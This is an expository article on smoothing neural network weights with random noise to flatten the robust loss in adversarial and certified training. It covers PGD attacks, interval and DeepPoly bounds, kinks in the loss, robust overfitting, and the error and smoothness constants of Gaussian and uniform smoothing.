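# Randomized smoothing of network weights to flatten the robust training loss

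## Background: robust training and the landscape of its loss

Randomized smoothing of network weights, or weight smoothing, trains a neural network by adding random noise to its weights and lowering the average loss over the resulting variations, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss only at the current weights. The technique is of interest in robust training, which aims to produce a network that stays accurate when someone tampers with its inputs, because the loss in robust training can change sharply when the weights change slightly.

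### The robust loss

An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can misclassify one that an attacker has altered, even when the change is so small that the image looks the same to the human eye (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Such an input is called an adversarial example.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data as they are, and this often leaves the network open to adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead let an attacker change each input before the loss is computed, and train the network against the worst change. For a training set of $N$ examples the problem is

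$$\min_{\theta} L(\theta), \qquad L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, $x_i$ is an input with correct label $y_i$, and $\ell$ is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The attacker picks the change $\delta$, of size at most the radius $\varepsilon$. $L(\theta)$ is the robust loss.

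The norm used to measure $\delta$ determines which changes the attacker can make. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attacker may change every pixel value, each by at most $\varepsilon$. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

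### Approximating the maximum from below and from above

Each evaluation of $L$ contains a maximisation over inputs, and in a neural network that inner problem is not concave. The usual approach is to search for a bad input with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at a random $\delta$ within the allowed radius and repeats, for $K$ steps under the $\ell_\infty$ norm,

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{x}\, \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big).$$

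Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then clips each entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. This search is the inner attack. Wu, Xia and Wang use a typical configuration for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, with ten steps of size 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. Every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so with ten steps, one update of the weights takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

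Adversarial training runs the inner attack, holds the resulting inputs fixed, and takes a gradient step on the weights. The attack finds an allowed input that may not be the worst one, so the loss there is a lower bound on the robust loss. An experiment by Mądry and colleagues bears on how loose this bound is. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The searches ended at maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attack using only gradients is unlikely to do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

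Certified training replaces the search with a calculation of an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Computing the worst case exactly is generally intractable because, as *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) points out, exact network verification is NP-complete. The simplest workable method is interval bound propagation. It starts with the interval of values that each pixel can take, uses these to compute an interval for each unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. The final intervals limit how far any wrong class's score can exceed the correct one's, and putting that limit into the cross-entropy gives the upper bound on the loss.

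The bound can be very loose because it is computed as if the units varied independently. For example, suppose a toy network copies its input into two units and subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but if the input lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. Tighter relaxations account for some of the dependencies between units but require more computation.

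The robust loss therefore lies between two quantities that a training procedure can evaluate:

$$L_{\text{attack}}(\theta) \;\le\; L(\theta) \;\le\; L_{\text{certified}}(\theta).$$

Both bounds on $L$ have drawbacks. Balauca and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks usually perform well in tests but remain hard to certify and sometimes fail against stronger attacks, while loose upper bounds constrain the network so much that it becomes less accurate on clean inputs. In practice, weight smoothing acts on one of these bounds, because nobody can compute $L$ itself for a large network. The bounds also differ in shape, and some of the tighter upper bounds jump as the weights change.

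### Two landscapes

A "loss landscape" pictures the loss as terrain, where height is the loss and position is whatever varies. In robust training, either the input or the weights can vary, and Wu and colleagues name the two landscapes separately. The input loss landscape shows how the loss changes around one image while the weights stay fixed. Weight smoothing concerns the weight loss landscape, which shows how the loss over the whole dataset changes as the weights move.

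The literature uses "loss landscape" inconsistently, sometimes for the loss as a function of the weights and sometimes for the loss as a function of the input. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) use "adversarial loss landscape" for the robust loss as a function of the weights. In *AdaGAT*, Liu et al. (2025) use the same phrase for plots along two directions in input space, a random direction and a PGD attack direction. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) also plots the loss around an image in its section on the "flatness of the loss landscape".

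Evidence about the loss landscape over inputs does not necessarily apply to the landscape over weights, or the reverse. Adversarial training flattens the input landscape by design, because it penalises any steep rise in loss near a training image. It does not directly flatten the weight landscape, and may even make it less flat. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound on how fast the gradient with respect to the weights can change, and that bound grows as the loss becomes flatter in the input.

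To plot the weight landscape of a robust loss, Wu and colleagues choose a random direction $d$ in weight space, move the weights to $\theta + \alpha d$, and rerun the inner attack at each value of $\alpha$. Two earlier groups had reused adversarial examples made for the original weights. Those examples are weaker against the shifted network, so the earlier plots badly underestimated the loss away from $\theta$ and did not show the expected link between the landscape and generalisation.

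### Smooth, Lipschitz and flat

Two of the properties that matter here limit how abruptly a function can change. A loss $L$ is Lipschitz if some constant $C$ satisfies

$$|L(\theta_1) - L(\theta_2)| \le C\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|$$

for all pairs of weights. This rules out jumps but allows kinks. A loss is smooth if the same kind of limit holds for its gradient:

$$\|\nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2)\| \le \beta\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|.$$

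The smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient can change from point to point. This matters because gradient descent chooses each step using only the gradient at the current point. With a finite $\beta$ and a suitable step size, gradient descent approaches a point where the gradient is zero. At a kink the gradient jumps, so no finite $\beta$ exists. Papers define smoothness differently. Liu and colleagues call a function smooth if its gradient is continuous, while Balauca and colleagues use smoothness to mean that the loss itself is Lipschitz.

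A minimum is flat if the loss rises little when the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises a lot. Flatness is different from smoothness, as two one-dimensional losses show. The parabola $50\theta^2$ is smooth, with constant 100, but its minimum is sharp because a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. The V-shaped loss $0.01|\theta|$ has a kink at its minimum, so it is not smooth for any constant, yet the same move raises the loss by only 0.001. Kanai and colleagues note that where second derivatives exist, the smoothness constant $\beta$ limits the curvature everywhere, so a small $\beta$ forces every minimum to be gently curved. If $\beta$ is large or infinite, minima can be either flat or sharp.

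Measuring flatness in millions of dimensions requires a choice of directions. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, define an average-case and a worst-case measure for the robust loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[L(\theta+\nu)\big] - L(\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\nu} L(\theta+\nu) - L(\theta),$$

and evaluate both on test examples. The gap between them is large in practice. Random changes $\nu$ can be as big as half the norm of each layer's weights and still give a usable measurement, whereas in the most harmful direction the loss climbs quickly at half a percent.

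They size $\nu$ relative to each layer because curvature depends on how the weights are scaled, an objection raised in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017). Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. In such a network, one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next by 10 without changing any output. This kind of rescaling does change the curvature, and can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp. When Stutz and colleagues rescaled an adversarially trained network, its largest curvature fell from 1990 to 505 under one rescaling and rose to 7936 under the opposite one, with no change in robustness. A claim that a method finds flatter minima therefore means little unless the measure of flatness corrects for scale.

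### Smoothing over weights and smoothing over inputs

Weight smoothing replaces the loss $L$ with its average under random changes to the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + z)\big].$$

The noise $z$ has one independent Gaussian entry per weight, with standard deviation $\sigma$. A common alternative is to draw $z$ uniformly from a ball of radius $u$. The expectation is outside the maximum in $L$, so the attacker responds to each noisy copy of the network separately, and adversarial training has to run the inner attack once per copy. The noise is used only during training, which produces a single ordinary network with weights $\theta$.

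Randomized smoothing comes from optimisation theory. Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright (2011), in *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization*, used it to speed up the minimisation of convex functions with kinks, a class that does not include the losses of deep networks. They write the smoothed function as $\mathbb{E}[f(x+Z)]$, where $Z$ is random noise and $x$ is the variable that the optimiser adjusts. In a neural network, $x$ corresponds to the weights rather than the input.

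In work on adversarial examples the name "randomized smoothing" usually refers to something else. The method of Cohen and colleagues, here called input smoothing, leaves the weights alone and adds Gaussian noise to the input when the classifier makes a prediction. The smoothed classifier returns whichever class the network chooses most often across the noisy copies of the image. If the top class has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, then no change to the image of Euclidean length below

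$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, for example, the radius is about 0.64. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the method gave correct and provably stable answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5.

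Weight smoothing yields no such certificate, because averaging over weights during training does not prove anything about how the trained network responds to a changed input. A guarantee requires verifying the network separately, which Balauca and colleagues do for every network they train, with or without smoothing.

### Robust overfitting

A low robust loss on the training set means that allowed changes to the training images do little harm. It does not guarantee the same for new images, and in practice robustness on training and new images differs widely. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that late in adversarial training, the robust loss keeps falling on the training data while robustness on test data gets worse, a pattern they named robust overfitting. In ordinary training, by contrast, test performance tends to keep improving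 or at least hold steady for as long as training runs.

The table gives their results for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Robust test error is the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies under a PGD attack.

| Dataset | Radius | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
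| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

Stopping training early recovers most of the lost robustness. On CIFAR-10 it brought plain adversarial training to 43.2% error, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a more elaborate training objective that many had regarded as a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and data augmentation, but none of these alone clearly beat early stopping.

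Researchers turned to the weight landscape because the input landscape could not explain robust overfitting. Adversarial training already controls the loss around each training image, yet the network of Wu and colleagues reached 84% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set and only 43% on the test set. The corresponding gap in ordinary training stays below 10 points, and researchers had long linked that gap to flatness in weight space. When Wu and colleagues plotted the robust loss over the weights, the landscape was flat up to the best epoch, the 103rd of 200, and grew sharper afterwards as the gap widened. Stutz and colleagues confirmed the pattern with their numerical measures and found that robustness tracked average-case flatness more closely than worst-case flatness. This finding is encouraging for weight smoothing, which also averages over random changes.

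These are correlations, and flatness alone does not ensure good test robustness. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the early-stopped network had the flattest landscape and the smallest gap, but not the best test robustness, because it had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its own training data. Fitting the training set closely is not always harmful, either. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that, for a simplified two-layer model and small enough attacks, the robust training loss can vanish while the robust test error stays small. Robust overfitting persists in practical networks, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists it as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

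Which loss is flat also matters. In catastrophic overfitting, a different failure of training with one-step attacks, robustness to stronger attacks collapses abruptly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) follows a straight line in weight space from a running average of the weights, which is still robust, to the collapsed network. Along that line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while robustness to a ten-step PGD attack fell by 69 to 77%. The training loss was flat only because it relied on a weak attack, so averaging it over nearby weights would not reveal the collapse either.

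## Why the robust loss has kinks and jumps

The robust loss can have kinks even when the ordinary loss has none, because it takes a maximum over inputs, and the worst input can switch suddenly as the weights move. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight $\theta$ and one input, $x = 1$. The ordinary loss, $\log(1+\exp(\theta x))$, is smooth and grows with $\theta x$. An attacker who can shift the input by up to $\varepsilon$ will therefore raise it to $1+\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive and lower it to $1-\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is negative. The robust loss is

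$$\log\big(1+\exp(\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|)\big).$$

The robust loss has slope $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ just to the left of $\theta = 0$ and $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ just to the right. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8.

With $\varepsilon = 1.2$ the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the kink is now the minimum, and the best model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that the same happens to linear classifiers with three or more classes once $\varepsilon$ is large enough. Gradient descent also has trouble converging to such a minimum. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step from just right of the kink moves the weight 0.11 to the left. Steps of about 0.01 then bring it back across the kink, and the cycle repeats. Near a smooth minimum the steps shrink because the gradient does, but here they stay large unless the learning rate falls.

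### The gradient at a kink

If a training example has a single worst input, Danskin's theorem on functions defined as maxima implies that its robust loss is differentiable, and the gradient is the ordinary gradient computed with that input held fixed. Adversarial training relies on this when it attacks first and then takes a gradient step. If several inputs tie for worst, the robust loss may not be differentiable. For convex losses, *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) gives the subgradients, which generalise the gradient to kinks, as all weighted averages of the gradients at the tied inputs. In the one-weight model, all inputs tie at $\theta = 0$ because the loss there is $\log 2$ for every input.

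Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem, that a small step against the gradient at any one worst input lowers the robust loss if that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which this step raises the loss at every learning rate.

A two-weight example shows how a gradient step can raise the robust loss. Suppose the loss is $\theta_1 + x'\theta_2$ and the attacker can choose any $x'$ from −2 to 2, so the robust loss is $\theta_1 + 2|\theta_2|$. At $\theta = (0, 0)$, every $x'$ gives the same loss, and the gradient at $x' = 2$ is $(1, 2)$. A step of size $t$ against this gradient leads to $(-t, -2t)$, where the robust loss is $-t + 4t = 3t$, up from 0. Lowering $\theta_1$ alone would have reduced the robust loss.

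It is unclear how much this harms training in practice. Latorre and colleagues designed a method to find a true descent direction, and with it, robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks that combine rectified linear units with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch. The researchers write that current theory cannot explain this result.

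### How far the gradient can jump

Liu and colleagues bound the change in the gradient for general models. They assume that the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights changes by at most $C_{\theta\theta}$ per unit change in the weights, and by at most $C_{\theta x}$ per unit change in the input. Let $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ be the worst inputs at weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Changing the weights first and the input second gives

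$$\|\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_1, x_1') - \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_2, x_2')\| \le C_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + C_{\theta x}\|x_1'-x_2'\|.$$

Both inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Averaging over the training set gives

$$\|\nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2)\| \le 2\varepsilon C_{\theta x} + C_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|.$$

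The constant term $2\varepsilon C_{\theta x}$ remains however close $\theta_2$ is to $\theta_1$, so the bound cannot guarantee smoothness.

If the ordinary loss is Lipschitz in the weights, the exact robust loss can have kinks but no jumps. Suppose an example's robust loss is higher at $\theta_1$ than at $\theta_2$, and let $x_1'$ be the worst-case input at $\theta_1$. The attacker could also use $x_1'$ at $\theta_2$, so the robust loss there is at least $\ell(\theta_2, x_1')$. The two robust losses therefore differ by at most $\ell(\theta_1, x_1') - \ell(\theta_2, x_1')$, which is at most the Lipschitz constant times the distance between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.

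The lower bound that adversarial training uses in place of the robust loss is not guaranteed to be continuous in the weights. A tiny change in the weights can flip the sign of a gradient component in a PGD step and send the search to a different local maximum. The resulting jumps in loss are probably small in practice, since Mądry and colleagues found that searches from different random starting points end at very similar loss values.

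Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of kinks in trained networks. Late in ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the gradient was close to zero. In adversarial training it stayed away from zero, and it was larger for larger $\varepsilon$. The weights may have been bouncing around kinks, but the measurement used gradients from small batches, which remain large even at a smooth minimum if the network does not fit its training data well. Larger attacks make the data harder to fit, so poor fit could also explain why the gradient was larger for larger $\varepsilon$.

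In a second, more direct test, Liu and colleagues moved the weights equal distances in opposite directions and compared the attacks that PGD found at the two points. Along random directions, the attacks were nearly identical and the robust error did not change. Along the direction of greatest curvature, the attacks differed much more and the robust error rose sharply. So the worst input does move with the weights, and it moves most along the direction where the loss is most curved. Comparing two points cannot show whether it moved gradually or jumped.

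### When the worst input moves gradually

The bound does not prove that the robust loss has kinks, because perfectly smooth functions also satisfy it. Kanai and colleagues point out that its proof ignores how the attack depends on the weights. It uses only the fact that two allowed inputs are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, even when the weights have barely changed. If the worst input instead moves by at most $\kappa$ times the change in the weights, the constant term disappears:

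$$\|\nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2)\| \le (C_{\theta\theta} + \kappa\, C_{\theta x})\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|.$$

The robust loss is then smooth, though its smoothness constant may be larger than that of the ordinary loss. Liu and colleagues had attributed the kinks to sudden changes in the worst input, but their bound does not establish when such changes occur.

Kanai and colleagues answer this for a linear classifier with two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and loss $\log(1+\exp(-y\theta^\top(x+\delta)))$. The attacker wants to make $y\theta^\top\delta$ as negative as possible. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the best choice is a change of length $\varepsilon$ pointing directly against $y\theta$:

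$$\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}.$$

This vector turns as the weights turn, at a rate of at most $\varepsilon/\|\theta\|_2$. The robust loss is therefore smooth with constant $C_{\theta\theta} + \varepsilon C_{\theta x}/\theta_{\min}$ on any region where the weights have norm at least $\theta_{\min}$. The only kink is at $\theta = 0$, where the direction of the attack can flip. The loss there is $\log 2$, about 0.69, so a gradient descent run that starts below this value and keeps lowering the loss never reaches $\theta = 0$.

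Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the best choice is to change every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$, with $\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_i)$. Since $\theta_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_i) = |\theta_i|$, and $y^2 = 1$,

$$-y\,\theta^\top(x+\delta) = -y\,\theta^\top x + \varepsilon\sum_i|\theta_i|,$$

and the robust loss of the example is

$$\log\big(1+\exp(-y\,\theta^\top x + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_1)\big).$$

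The kinks in the robust loss occur wherever one of the weights is zero. The allowed inputs form a cube around $x$, and the attack is always at one of its corners. As long as no weight changes sign, the attack stays at the same corner, and the robust loss has the same smoothness constant $C_{\theta\theta}$ as the ordinary loss. When $\theta_i$ crosses zero, the attack jumps to a neighbouring corner at distance $2\varepsilon$, however small the change in the weight.

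The size of each kink follows from the derivative with respect to $\theta_i$, which is

$$s\,\big(-y\,x_i + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_i)\big),$$

where $s$ is the probability that the model gives the wrong class on the attacked input. As $\theta_i$ crosses zero, this derivative jumps by $2\varepsilon s$. Every training example has its kinks in the same places, so averaging over the data does not remove them. The jump in the average loss is $2\varepsilon$ times the average of $s$. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$ that is at most 0.063, and it is much less once the model classifies most attacked inputs confidently and correctly.

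Kanai and colleagues' results for deep networks are local and conditional because there is no formula for the worst input. If the worst input lies strictly inside the allowed region and the loss curves downward around it with curvature at least $c$, the worst input moves gradually as the weights change, and the robust loss is locally smooth with constant $C_{\theta\theta} + C_{\theta x}^2/c$. They prove a similar result for a worst input on the boundary of an $\ell_2$ ball. The proof does not extend to the $\ell_\infty$ cube, because the $\ell_\infty$ norm lacks the second derivatives it needs. The loss can still be smooth with the cube, however, as in a small nonlinear model they plotted, where part of the $\ell_\infty$ loss surface was smooth because the worst inputs there lay inside the cube.

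These conditions also fail when the worst input switches from one local maximum to another, which can happen under either norm. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD restarts often end far apart with nearly equal losses, so a small change in the weights could plausibly change which maximum is highest. Kinks therefore probably occur in deep networks under both norms, but nobody has measured how common or how large they are.

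### From kinks to robust overfitting

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* that the lack of smoothness may also explain robust overfitting. Their argument uses uniform stability. A training algorithm is $\tau$-uniformly stable if replacing any one of its $N$ training examples changes the trained network's expected loss by at most $\tau$ on every possible input. The expected gap between the algorithm's training loss and its loss on new data is then at most $\tau$.

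If the loss is smooth and convex and the learning rate is small enough, a gradient step on the same example never moves two sets of weights further apart. The two runs can therefore separate only on steps that use the replaced example, which happen about once every $N$ steps. With more data, these steps are rarer and the gap is smaller.

At a kink, a step on the same example can push the runs apart. In the one-weight model with $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, weights of 0.001 and −0.001 move to about −0.109 and 0.009 in a single step. To account for this, Xiao and colleagues call a loss $\eta$-approximately smooth if

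$$\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\| \le \beta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + \eta.$$

By the bound of Liu and colleagues, the robust loss satisfies this with $\eta = 2\varepsilon C_{\theta x}$. Every step can then add up to $\eta$ times the learning rate to the distance between the runs, whichever example it uses. For a convex loss with Lipschitz constant $G$, after $T$ steps at learning rate $\lambda$,

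$$\text{generalisation gap} \le G\Big(\eta + \frac{2G}{N}\Big)\lambda T.$$

The $2G/N$ part shrinks as the dataset grows, but the $\eta$ part does not. For non-convex losses, such as those of deep networks, *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarises the corresponding bound as $O(T^q\varepsilon + T^q/N)$, with $q$ between 0 and 1. Ordinary training has only the second term. Later work has reused the argument, including *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, and *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025), which extends it to training spread across a network of machines.

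The link to robust overfitting comes from adding the optimisation error, meaning how far training still is from the lowest possible training loss. In the convex case the bound on this error contains a term proportional to $1/T$, which falls as training continues, while the bound on the generalisation gap grows with $T$. The sum is smallest at

$$T^* = \frac{D}{\lambda\sqrt{G\eta + 2G^2/N}},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. Larger attacks mean a larger $\eta$ and an earlier best stopping point. The 2022 experiments agree with the direction of this prediction. At a fixed learning rate, robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fell faster for larger $\varepsilon$.

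An upper bound alone cannot explain robust overfitting, because the bound can rise while the gap stays the same. Showing that kinks cause the gap to grow would require a lower bound. Xiao and colleagues prove one of order $\eta\lambda\sqrt{T} + G\lambda T/N$, but it applies to the distance between the two sets of weights rather than to test loss, and only for some functions that meet their conditions. They do not show that a real network's robust loss is one of these functions. Kanai and colleagues' objection applies here too, since $\eta$ comes from the same constant term. Wherever the worst input moves gradually, the robust loss satisfies the definition with $\eta = 0$ and a larger $\beta$.

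The theory also does not distinguish strong attacks from weak ones. Xiao and colleagues allow for an imperfect inner attack and get a bound of the same order, although they note that weak attacks lead to worse generalisation in practice. They suggest that their assumptions or the stability framework may be too weak, and call their account of robust overfitting "a possible explanation". The 2024 paper offers somewhat better evidence. Its algorithm smooths the problem with a Moreau envelope, which removes the $T^q\varepsilon$ term from the bound, and it also reduced robust overfitting in experiments. But the algorithm changes training in other ways too, so these results do not establish that kinks cause robust overfitting.

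### Jumps in certified training

The upper bound that certified training minimises can jump even though the exact robust loss cannot. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) reports jumps in the losses from several convex relaxations, which replace each nonlinear unit with simpler bounds. Interval bound propagation gives a continuous loss, but some tighter methods switch between rules as the weights change, which can make the loss jump.

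DeepPoly, also known as CROWN, is one of these tighter methods. Suppose the input $v$ to a rectified linear unit ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$. DeepPoly bounds the output from above by the line through $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The lower bound is either the constant 0 or the line $v$, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two bounds. This area is $u(u-l)/2$ with the constant and $|l|(u-l)/2$ with the line, so the method uses the line when $u > |l|$ and the constant otherwise. When $u$ rises past $|l|$, the lower bound at $v = l$ jumps from 0 to $l$.

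Balauca and colleagues show the effect on a network with one unit and one weight,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1, \qquad x\in[-1,1].$$

The unit's input ranges from $w-1$ to $w+1$. For $w$ between −1 and 1, the upper end is further from zero than the lower end exactly when $w$ is positive. If $w$ is zero or negative, DeepPoly uses the constant 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. If $w$ is positive, it uses the line $x+w$, whose smallest value is $w-1$, and the lower bound on the output is $w$. Outside this range the unit is always off or always on, and the same two formulas hold, so

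$$\text{lower bound} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w\le 0,\\ w & \text{if } w>0.\end{cases}$$

As $w$ rises through zero, DeepPoly's bound drops from 1 to almost 0, although the true minimum output stays at 1 for every $w$ up to 1. Interval bound propagation finds this minimum exactly, even though it is usually the looser method. DeepPoly does worse here because it chooses its lower line to minimise an area, which does not always give the best bound on the final output.

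Suppose we run gradient descent on this lower bound, starting from $w = 0.05$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The slope is 1, so the first step moves the weight to $w = -0.05$, and the bound rises from 0.05 to 1. The slope there is zero, so the weight stays there. The gradient on either side of the jump contains no information about the value on the other.

Real networks show the same behaviour. Balauca and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with PGD and plotted its certified loss as the weights moved along one direction. The interval loss was continuous and smooth, but the DeepPoly loss jumped. So did the loss from CROWN-IBP, a hybrid of DeepPoly and interval bounds that takes less compute than DeepPoly.

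Jovanović and colleagues have evidence that tighter relaxations do worse in training because they are harder to optimise. They prove that if one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, the best weights for it certify at least as many inputs as the best weights for the other. The hBox relaxation is strictly tighter than interval bounds, yet when they trained the same MNIST network with each, hBox certified 83.7% of images and interval bounds certified 86.8%. Gradient descent had evidently missed better weights for hBox. The hBox loss also jumps, because the method tracks a unit's dependence on earlier units only while that unit cannot switch between on and off.

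Training can be difficult even without jumps. The DeepZ relaxation uses a lower line with slope $u/(u-l)$, which changes gradually, so it avoids the switch that causes jumps in DeepPoly's loss. Yet training with DeepZ certified only 69.8% of images, slightly below the 70.2% for DeepPoly. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, meaning that the loss depends on the weights in a strongly nonlinear way even where it is continuous.

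## What averaging over noisy weights does to the loss

Averaging the loss over noisy copies of the weights turns an abrupt change in the loss into a gradual one. Near a kink, some copies fall on one side and some on the other. As the weights move past the kink, the share of copies on each side changes gradually, and so does the average slope.

### Averaging as convolution

Let $p$ be the density of the noise. The smoothed loss is

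$$\int L(\theta+z)\,p(z)\,dz = \int L(w)\,p(w-\theta)\,dw.$$

The second integral uses $w = \theta + z$ for the noisy weights. Mathematicians call it the convolution of the loss with the noise density, since both kinds of noise considered here are symmetric. In this form $\theta$ appears only in the density, so differentiating with respect to $\theta$ means differentiating $p$, and $L$ itself needs no derivative. For Gaussian noise the result is

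$$\nabla L_\sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+z)\,z\big].$$

Further derivatives multiply the Gaussian density by higher powers of $z$. The density falls off so fast that the integrals still converge, as *Reflected Anchored Langevin Algorithms* (2026) points out for Lipschitz functions, which grow at most linearly. The smoothed loss therefore has derivatives of every order.

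The argument fails for noise drawn uniformly from a ball, because the density jumps to zero at the ball's edge and has no derivative there. Smoothing still makes a Lipschitz loss differentiable. The original loss has a gradient at almost every point, so the noise has zero probability of landing on a kink, and the gradient of the smoothed loss is the average of the original gradients over the ball. When the ball moves slightly, only a few gradients enter or leave the average at its edge, so the average changes gradually. Its rate of change can still jump, so uniform noise guarantees only a first derivative.

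### Error and smoothness

Smoothing changes the loss's values as well as rounding its shape. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $G$, adding a noise vector $z$ to the weights changes the loss by at most $G\|z\|$, so the smoothed loss differs from the original by at most $G$ times the average length of the noise. That average is at most $u$ for noise drawn from a ball of radius $u$. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $d$ weights, it is at most $\sigma\sqrt d$, because the expected squared length is $d\sigma^2$.

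The smoothness constant in the Gaussian case follows from the gradient formula. Take two sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and any direction $v$ of length 1. The gradients differ along $v$ by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(L(\theta_1+z)-L(\theta_2+z)\big)\,v^\top z\Big].$$

The difference in losses is at most $G\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$ for every $z$. The other factor, $v^\top z$, is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ regardless of the number of weights, so its average absolute value is about $0.80\sigma$. The smoothness constant is therefore at most $0.80\,G/\sigma$. In *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization*, Duchi and colleagues obtain the same constant for convex functions by measuring how much the two distributions of noisy weights overlap, and round it up to $G/\sigma$.

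For noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $u$, the constant is $G\sqrt d/u$. The factor $\sqrt d$ arises because the noise has a standard deviation of $u/\sqrt{d+2}$ along any one direction. Shifting the weights by about that much, a tiny distance compared with the radius, is enough to substantially reduce the overlap between the noise distributions centered at the old and new weights.

| Noise | Largest change in the loss | Smoothness constant |
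|---|---|---|
| Uniform ball of radius $u$ | $Gu$ | $G\sqrt d/u$ |
| Gaussian with deviation $\sigma$ | $G\sigma\sqrt d$ | $G/\sigma$ |

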